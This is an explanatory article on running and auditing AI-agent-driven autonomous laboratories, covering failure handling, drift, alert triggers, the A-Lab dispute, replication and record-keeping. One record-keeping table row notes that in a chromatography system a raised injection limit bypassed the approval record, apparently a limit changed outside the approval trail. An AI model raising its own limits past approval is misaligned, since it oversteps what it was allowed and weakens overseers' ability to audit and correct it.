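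With a length scale of 10 percentage points, a false value at 60% would barely affect predictions at 33%. The real optimiser avoided everything above 20% after the 60% failure, so its length scale was probably longer. An extreme value can also hide real differences if the software rescales the results before fitting. With 13 readings near 72° and one of 180°, the standard deviation is about 29°, so a real difference of 2° becomes only 0.07 standard deviations after rescaling.

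### When a penalty makes sense

Entering a bad score is reasonable when the settings caused the failure. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system that grows thin films and scores each one from the light it transmits. When conditions far from the best ones produced no usable score, the program entered the worst value measured so far. This steered the optimiser away from those conditions without inventing an extreme number.

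The approach builds on *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022), in which Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues examined how the value entered for a failure changes the model's predictions. They also studied a classifier, a separate model that learns which settings fail. Wakabayashi and Otsuka include "the automated analysis returned a valid value" among the conditions that such a model can learn.

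Neither method would have suited the RAISE failures, because both would have led the optimiser to avoid good mixtures near 33% ethanol. The laboratory first has to find out whether the recipe or the equipment is at fault. It can repeat the failed recipe and then run one that worked earlier. If only the first one fails again, its settings are probably at fault, but if both fail, the equipment probably is. RAISE takes about one measurement a minute, so this check would have been quick.

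### Drift

A drifting instrument is harder to detect because it keeps returning plausible numbers. Repeated measurements of a reference sample can reveal the drift, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends deciding beforehand how large a change should trigger a response. When the change exceeds that limit, the laboratory pauses, quarantines the suspect results and recalibrates. The quarantine should include every result since the last good reference reading, because the drift could have started at any time after it.

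The alarm limit can't be tighter than the instrument's ordinary scatter. The three RAISE readings of one mixture have a standard deviation of about 1.2°, although three readings give only a rough estimate. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not go off if a single reference reading changed by less than 3.7°, which is more than the 2.8° by which the campaign missed its target. Averaging four readings would halve the limit.

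A constant error harms the search less than one that changes. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) tested this offline by making every reading 20% too high or too low in public data on microfluidic devices, which handle liquids in tiny channels. Searches that kept updating their models still reached the target in about three to five measurements on average. A model that started with perfect predictions but never updated them needed about six to seven.

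But the test also put the target on the faulty scale, so it shows only that the search stays efficient. If the target were a true angle of 65°, a real instrument that reads 20% too high would lead a laboratory to the wrong liquid.

### A yield of zero

In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign, the first valid run gave a yield of exactly 0%, and the platform marked the analysis as passed. The operator asked the agent to investigate. While the next experiments ran, the agent downloaded the raw NMR spectrum and confirmed that the instrument had used the intended fluorine measurement.

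The spectrum had a strong peak at −76.5 parts per million (ppm), the unit for positions along its scale. The agent thought this peak probably came from a compound related to the TFAA reagent. The product's peak should have been between −61 and −55 ppm, but the largest signal there was less than 4% as high as the main peak and looked like background noise. The agent therefore confirmed that no product peak was present. The zero was a real bad result, so it was correct to send it to the optimiser.

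The strong peak was useful too, because it showed that the instrument worked and that fluorinated material had reached it. Without that peak, the missing product peak could have meant that the tube was empty. The agent had therefore ruled out a failed measurement, but not every failure in preparing the sample. For example, the spectrum couldn't show whether the robot had added the right amount of catalyst.

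#### The five-zero rule

The operator had also told the agent it could stop the campaign after five or six zeros in a row. The agent's program set the limit at five, because a long run of zeros may mean the instrument has stopped detecting the product.

Whether five is a good limit depends on how common real zeros are. In the human-directed campaign on the same reaction, 27 of the 50 experiments gave no yield. If zeros occurred at random at that rate, a 50-experiment campaign would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching the limit at least once, even if the instrument was working properly.

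The rule also missed a likely problem in the agent's own campaign. The five results after the record yield of 58.8% were 54.5%, 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%. There were never more than two zeros in a row, so the program continued and sent all three zeros to the optimiser as valid results. The technician later advised the operator to discard every run after the record. The robot's next campaign had "refilled stocks" in its name, so a reagent may have been running out.

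A rule to stop after three zeros in any five results would have halted the campaign at the last of these zeros. Comparing each yield with the surrogate model's prediction might have revealed the problem sooner, if the model expected good yields from those recipes. Discarding everything was cautious, but it probably removed at least one sound result, since a recipe similar to the one that had given 54.5% gave 52.3% after the refill.

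#### Plausible numbers from failed checks

Some failed measurements still returned a yield. The first run of experiment 17 gave 25.0%, but the product's peak was wider than the quality check's 0.2 ppm limit. A repeat with a narrower peak passed and gave 48.5%. Experiment 19 gave 27.0% and 25.7% in two failed runs, then 45.1% in a third run that passed.

The program withheld the failed values from the optimiser, which would otherwise have underrated some of the best recipes by nearly half. But when a run is repeated until it passes, the passing result isn't conclusive. The two failed runs of experiment 19 agreed closely, and nobody repeated the one that passed. Accepting the passing run was defensible because the rule concerned the width of the peak, not the yield, but a second passing run would have been much stronger evidence.

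### When to alert the agent or a person

The agent can help with problems it can investigate in files, such as an odd spectrum or an impossible search limit. A person must handle anything that needs physical work at the bench or authority to change the campaign. Most of the triggers below come from the two physical campaigns of Möller and colleagues, but the choice of whom to alert is partly a suggestion.

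| Trigger | What the software does first | Whom to alert next |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement returns no value or fails its quality check | Repeats the recipe up to two or three times | The agent, to inspect the raw data; a person if a known recipe also fails |
| The platform rejects a setting as impossible | Sends the optimiser no value and doesn't retry | The agent, to propose a corrected search space for approval |
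| Five experiments in a row give zero yield | Pauses the campaign | The agent, to inspect the spectra; a person, to check the reagents and instrument |
| A run takes more than five times as long as usual | Reports that it is overdue | A person who can check the equipment |
| The same equipment fault happens twice in a row | Stops restarting the campaign automatically | A person at the robot |
| A reference sample moves outside its limit | Pauses and quarantines the recent results | A person, to recalibrate |

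The flow-chemistry campaign's monitor filtered out routine messages because too many alerts waste money and attention. Each model call cost about 10 cents, and the program checked the robot every three minutes. Calling the model at every check would have meant 680 calls over the robot's 34 working hours, costing about $67. Half-hourly heartbeats would need 68 calls and cost about $7.

Stopping too readily wastes equipment time. At first, any failed quality check halted the flow-chemistry campaign until the operator decided what to do. The second run of experiment 19 failed the check because its peak was 0.215 ppm wide, just over the limit. File timestamps show that more than 21 hours passed before the campaign resumed with a third run.

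The operator later allowed three automatic repeats per recipe. If a third of runs failed the check at random, about 1% of recipes would fail all four attempts. A repeat usually takes an hour or less, so this is a much faster way to handle an occasional bad spectrum.

Alerts can also come too late or not at all. Most flow-chemistry runs took 40 to 60 minutes, so a rule that waits for five times the usual duration lets a stuck run block the robot for three to five hours. In Liu and colleagues' chromatography system, the background program starts an agent turn only when a new result arrives. A measurement that never finishes produces no result, so a laboratory that copies this design also needs a timer.

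When the software can't determine what happened, it should record the outcome as unknown. Near the end of the flow-chemistry campaign, the agent lost contact with the robot's server during a run. It stopped checking at the operator's request, and it marked the run as neither completed nor failed. Similarly, the robot's own software never shuts down a campaign merely because it can't determine whether the experiment is still running.

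A laboratory can test its triggers by causing harmless faults on purpose. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends this for measuring how often a validity check makes mistakes. On a platform like RAISE, someone could measure a known liquid, move the backlight slightly and measure the liquid again to see whether the software retries, raises an alert or records a wrong angle without warning.

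### What people still repair by hand

A person often has to fix something even after a good alert, as when a rack jams or a starting material runs out at the A-Lab. Sisson reports that in the lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Other manual work is part of the normal routine. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes a platform at NIST that makes metal-organic frameworks. People dissolve the ingredients beforehand, and the robot combines the solutions, heats them, and washes and dries the product. A balance and a camera on the platform can record the yield and colour, but most other measurements take place elsewhere, on semi-automated instruments that handle up to 16 samples at a time.

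This arrangement can delay the discovery of a mistake. A synthesis takes about two days, and McDannald and colleagues expect the measurements to take roughly another day. If somebody prepares a solution at the wrong concentration, every sample made from it will be wrong, and the robot may finish them all without reporting an error. The results would look like a sudden change in the chemistry or a drifting instrument, and the agent could identify the cause only if it had a record of which samples shared that solution.

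Möller and colleagues argue that agents need access to camera images, raw measurements and equipment status to diagnose such problems. With images from RAISE, the agent might have noticed that the backlight had moved, but someone at the bench would still have had to move it back.

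## Checking the result and keeping a record that others can repeat

When a campaign ends, the software reports the recipe with the best score. That score is usually too high, because the recipe came first partly on its quality and partly because its measurement happened to come out high. The laboratory can find out how much of the score was luck by making the recipe again and measuring the result.

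### Repeating the best recipe

Suppose all 30 recipes in a campaign have a true yield of 50%, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each reading has a 2.3% chance of being at least 4 points too high, so the chance that at least one of the 30 is that high is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. On average, the highest reading is about 4 points above the true yield. The campaign would then report a yield of about 54% and appear to have found an improvement, even though all the recipes have the same true yield.

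The effect is smaller in practice because real recipes differ in their true yields. If those yields vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the readings. The best reading is then about 9 points above the average, and about 1.8 of those points come from noise. But the effect partly returns when an optimiser succeeds, because its later recipes tend to be similar and about equally good. Picking the best of 15 equally good recipes still overstates the yield by about 3.5 points.

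Only fresh repeats correct the overestimate in a winning recipe's original reading. If that reading is 54% and the recipe's true average yield is 50%, averaging the reading with one repeat gives 52% on average, still 2 points too high. The average of four fresh repeats alone has a standard error of 1 point. In the catalyst experiments of Yeow and colleagues, 15 repeats of each winning recipe made the comparison between chemists and the language model much more reliable than the original readings would have. The 58.8% yield in the flow-chemistry campaign of Müller and colleagues is a single reading out of 23, so the recipe's average yield may well be lower.

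A repeat also has to include the steps that could have gone wrong. Liu and colleagues ran each reaction on their oxidant plate in only one well. The four wells, in order of increasing permanganate, gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best well's signal. The instrument maker's software found nearly the same pattern, so the agent's analysis probably didn't cause the dip at the third amount. The dip could be real chemistry or a mistake in pipetting by hand. New reactions could settle this because they would repeat the pipetting, which injecting the old samples again would not do.

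Repeating an experiment can't show that the product is the wrong compound, because the same misidentification would happen each time. Liu and colleagues checked for this by making the expected dye compound with a different, published method. The compound matched the campaign's product in both its chromatographic behaviour and its mass spectrum. A long dispute over the A-Lab in Berkeley also centred on product identification.

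### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days, out of 58 predicted materials it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. An algorithm analysed each X-ray pattern, classified the synthesis as a success or a failure, and changed the recipe if it had failed. A false success would therefore have added to the total and ended the search for a working recipe.

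Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on the social network X. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group runs the A-Lab, replied in December. According to Chemistry World, Ceder posted additional data and argued that they confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

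Palgrave and chemists at Princeton then published a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 claimed products, including some that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They blamed most of the errors on the automated use of Rietveld refinement, a method that adjusts a model of a crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. A good fit doesn't prove that the model is right, because a known compound, or a mixture of several, may fit just as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers should rule out every known material that could plausibly have formed before claiming a new one.

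Their other main objection was that the predictions ignored disorder. In many known crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random. A prediction that gives each metal its own positions describes a different, ordered crystal, which can look like a new material. If the two metals scatter X-rays similarly, the diffraction pattern may not show which version the laboratory made. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

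The A-Lab team corrected its paper in 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, but not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. *Nature* had reviewers assess the reanalysis. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the amended total is 36 compounds from 57 targets, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%.

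The correction withdraws the claim that most readers took from the original paper, but it doesn't end the disagreement over identification. Szymanski and colleagues stand by 36 compounds, while Leeman and colleagues consider most of the products misidentified. Where an ordered and a disordered crystal give nearly the same X-ray pattern, reanalysing that pattern won't distinguish them, so the laboratory needs a different kind of measurement. Still, because the X-ray data existed, outsiders could challenge individual compounds and the team could reanalyse them more than two years later, which a table of successes and failures would not have allowed.

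### Comparing methods at an equal budget

A confirmed recipe shows that the campaign found something good, but a simpler method might have found it too. Liu and colleagues say that a fair test of their chromatography agent would include random selection with fixed seeds, a fixed or greedy schedule, and a suitably tuned Bayesian optimiser, all with the same information, budget and scoring rules. The test would also score three outcomes separately: finding the best well, finding the best oxidant and amount, and ranking all the oxidants.

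The success rate of random selection is easy to calculate when the candidates form a short list. A random choice of 4 wells out of 28 includes the best one 14% of the time, and a choice of 8 does so 29% of the time. The agent found the best well in two of three simulated campaigns with four injections and in all three with eight. Random selection would do at least that well about 6% and 2% of the time, respectively, so the agent's results were probably not luck. But they are little evidence of the value of its reasoning, because starting with the largest amount of each oxidant would also have beaten random selection.

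The laboratory should choose the optimiser's kernel, initial design and acquisition function with some care, using data separate from the test problem, because tuning on the test problem gives the optimiser an unfair advantage. Starting every method from the same initial experiments prevents any of them from benefiting from luckier starting data.

An equal budget has to cover everything the methods use up. For instance, Müller and colleagues made five physical measurements to check the set-up for the contact-angle campaign. They disclose these measurements but leave them out of the published course of the campaign. A comparison should count them if the other method didn't need them. The choice of budget can also decide which method wins, as it did when the human-directed flow-chemistry campaign came out ahead at equal spending on consumables.

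One campaign per method is rarely enough. In Cissé and colleagues' simulated catalyst search, the hybrid with GPT-5 found the maximum in 9 of 20 runs, so a laboratory that ran it once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Even three successes in three campaigns are consistent with a true success rate of only 37%.

Few laboratories have the resources for 20 physical campaigns. A less demanding option is to measure every candidate in a modest set, then run many campaigns in software that reveals each result only after the method selects that candidate. Such a test can't cover recipes outside the set, equipment faults or drift. A laboratory could add two or three short physical campaigns with different initial experiments and see whether they reach similar yields.

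### Three kinds of repetition

Checking a campaign can mean rerunning its best recipe, replaying the optimiser's choices or repeating the agent's decisions, and a record that is good enough for one of these can be useless for another.

#### Rerunning the best recipe

Repeating a reaction from its written record needs no optimiser or language model, so it remains possible after the original software is gone. The best reaction on the oxidant plate, for example, contained 100 microlitres of the starting compound at 20 millimolar, 40 microlitres of permanganate at 0.20 molar and 60 microlitres of water. It ran for 16 hours on a shaker at setting 3. Another chemist could follow all of this except the shaker setting, because setting 3 on a different shaker may be faster or slower.

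The record should give physical quantities as well as the numbers entered into the machine, because the same setting can have different effects on different machines. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* that some centrifuges accept a speed in revolutions per minute while others accept a force, and that the conversion depends on the rotor. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, a sample 10 centimetres from the axis experiences about 1,000 times gravity, and one at 15 centimetres about 1,500 times.

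#### Replaying the optimiser's choices

To replay a campaign, the laboratory loads the specification and the initial results, runs the optimiser to get its next suggestion and compares that with the saved one. It then adds the result of the experiment that was actually run and repeats the comparison. It should use the real history at every step because there may be no measurement for a recipe that only the replayed optimiser suggested.

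Reproducing the suggestions exactly requires the same random seed and software versions. If experiments ran in parallel, the replay also needs the order in which results arrived and a list of the experiments still running when each suggestion was made. When a suggestion doesn't match, comparing the saved predictions with the replayed ones helps locate the cause. If the predictions also differ, the data or the fitted model must have changed. If they agree, the difference probably arose in the search for the highest acquisition score.

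#### Repeating the agent's decisions

This is the hardest of the three, partly because a language model usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely ones. Its provider may also withdraw the version the campaign used. The contact-angle campaign used GPT-5.5 for the coordinating agent and GPT-5.4 for the specialists, so nobody could repeat it exactly if either model were withdrawn.

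The prompt also contains more than what the scientist typed. The agent of Angelopoulos and colleagues receives an automatic briefing that depends on the laboratory's current equipment and the page on the scientist's screen. In La Agente Óptima, the specialist carries notes from earlier tasks into new ones, so the same request may start from different notes a month later. The chromatography agent can search the web, and the results change over time. Operators also give advice during a run in response to what the agent has just done, so that advice may no longer make sense if the agent acts differently in a repeat run.

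Small differences accumulate over a campaign. If a campaign depends on ten independent decisions and the agent repeats each one 95% of the time, it repeats the whole sequence only about 60% of the time. An early difference can also change the code that the agent writes, and that code affects every later experiment.

A few measurements show how much results vary when the same prompt is repeated. The EOS agent was given one prompt 35 times and produced 33 correct campaigns and two with unrelated errors. In the simulated chromatography campaigns with four injections, two runs with the same prompt found the best well and a third missed it. The simulator always returned the same file for a given well, so measurement noise can't explain the difference. In the catalyst experiments, GPT-5.1's two runs started from the same data and ended with recipes that averaged 117 and 103 micromoles of hydrogen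 per hour, but the physical measurements also varied.

It is therefore more useful to run the same request several times and report the spread of results than to expect a second agent to take the same steps. A reader auditing one campaign needs the decisions its agent made, and a good record preserves these even after the model is no longer available.

### What to save

A record that supports all three kinds of checking contains:

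- the protocol and campaign specification, with the version of every program and language model;
- the code that the agent wrote, including versions it later replaced, and which experiments each version ran;
- the random seeds for the initial design and the optimiser;
- the raw instrument files, with calibrations and reference measurements;
- failed and rejected runs, with their error messages;
- each suggestion, with its source, its predicted result and the reason for it;
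- the full text that the language model received, including automatic briefings, stored notes and the operator's messages;
- every approval and change, with its time and author.

None of the three main systems in the table covers the whole list. "Unclear" means that the developers' descriptions leave the point open.

| Record | EOS | La Agente Óptima | Chromatography system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Keeps the protocol and optimiser files; unclear whether old versions survive an edit | Keeps one specification per campaign and opens a new campaign for a correction | Keeps versioned plans |
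| Generated code | Keeps the files that the agent writes | Keeps the campaign program and its output in the workspace | Keeps the code as part of the tool-call history |
| Random seeds | Unclear | Keeps them with each suggestion | Has no optimiser; the language model chooses |
| Instrument data | Keeps results and output files | Keeps results; raw spectra stay with the platform | Keeps raw files and analyses |
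| Failed runs | Keeps the status of each task | Keeps failures in local records and, after the contact-angle repair, out of the optimiser's data | Keeps failed measurements and the agent's notes on them |
| Reasons for suggestions | Unclear | Keeps the acquisition score, prediction and uncertainty | Keeps notes and tool calls, but clearing the chat erases the agent's reasoning log |
| Author and time of changes | Can't verify who used the interfaces that have no login | Keeps what happened and when; a technician signs for the vial layout | Keeps the signed-in owner and the agent's identity, but the raised injection limit bypassed the approval record |

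La Agente Óptima has the most complete record of the optimiser's choices, and the chromatography system has the most complete record of the agent's actions. Both records are less complete on what people do at the bench. The agent's records from the contact-angle campaign, for instance, left out the shifted backlight that explained the failed measurements. Liu and colleagues plan a single log for sample preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions. Until laboratories have one, a short form for bench events, with the time and a name, would supply much of the missing information.

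Each measurement also needs an identifier that links it to the suggestion it tests. The connection to the contact-angle robot does not include one, so the software runs one experiment at a time and checks that the returned mixture matches the requested one. This prevents mix-ups but rules out parallel experiments.

A laboratory can test its record by picking an experiment from the middle of a campaign and giving the files to a colleague who wasn't involved. The colleague should be able to find the settings, the code that ran, the raw data and the reason the experiment was chosen for the campaign without asking anyone. The test should wait until the campaign has really finished, because an earlier export can be incomplete. The exported history of the chromatography campaign, for example, doesn't include a refusal that happened after the export.

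### Confining the agent to fixed schemas

Another approach is to reduce the number of decisions that depend on the language model's exact words. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a scientist and an agent discuss anything but allowing the software to run only registered workflows. A schema specifies which inputs each workflow needs and which values it accepts. If an input is missing or invalid, nothing runs and the agent asks the scientist about it.

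In their example, a scientist wants to design a low-chromium alloy. The agent searches the registry, the scientist picks version 2.1 of an alloy-design workflow, and the agent asks for the inputs that the schema requires. The final request contains the workflow's name and a value for every input, so anyone with access to the same registry and data can submit it again without a language model. When the scientist later asks for a different validation method, the system reuses the old request and changes one value, so the record shows exactly how the two runs differ.

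Checking the whole workflow catches errors that checks on single tool calls miss. For example, one step might load a table and the next might train a model on a column the table doesn't have. Each call could be valid by itself, but the workflow would fail.

The evidence for this design is indirect. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts at nine companies and one independent consultancy, and found a tension between repeatable execution and flexible conversation at all ten. They also had language models from three companies score 20 existing software systems from 1 to 5 on each quality, in 15 sessions with the same prompt. No system scored near the top on both. Scores agreed closely across sessions for flexibility (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less for repeatable execution (0.80).

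Agreement between models shows that the scores are consistent but does not establish that they are correct. The trade-off is partly built into the scale, because only systems with almost no structural constraints can get the top score for flexibility. Eight of the ten authors are affiliated with Intellegens, which sells machine-learning software, and they recruited the experts from its customers. Most importantly, they have not yet tested a working system with users, so nobody knows how often scientists would need something the registry lacks.

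In the proposed design, the agent can't write a new workflow during a session, whereas the EOS agent's main job is to write new protocols. This limit would soon become apparent in a physical laboratory. Strickland and colleagues suggest letting a language model draft additions to the registry, subject to the same checks. They also acknowledge that a valid request can be scientifically inappropriate, and that exact repetition still requires fixed seeds and software versions.

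*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) applies a similar division to computational research. The language model only identifies the scientist's intent, and ordinary code turns that intent into a workflow, so identical intents always produce identical workflows. But the model could interpret the same request in two ways, leading to different workflows, which is a good reason to save the interpretation along with the request.

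Yang and colleagues propose storing each physical experiment as a versioned file without machine-specific commands. They have used this design to run a conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. They intend the files to work in other laboratories too, and running the same file on different equipment elsewhere would test that directly.
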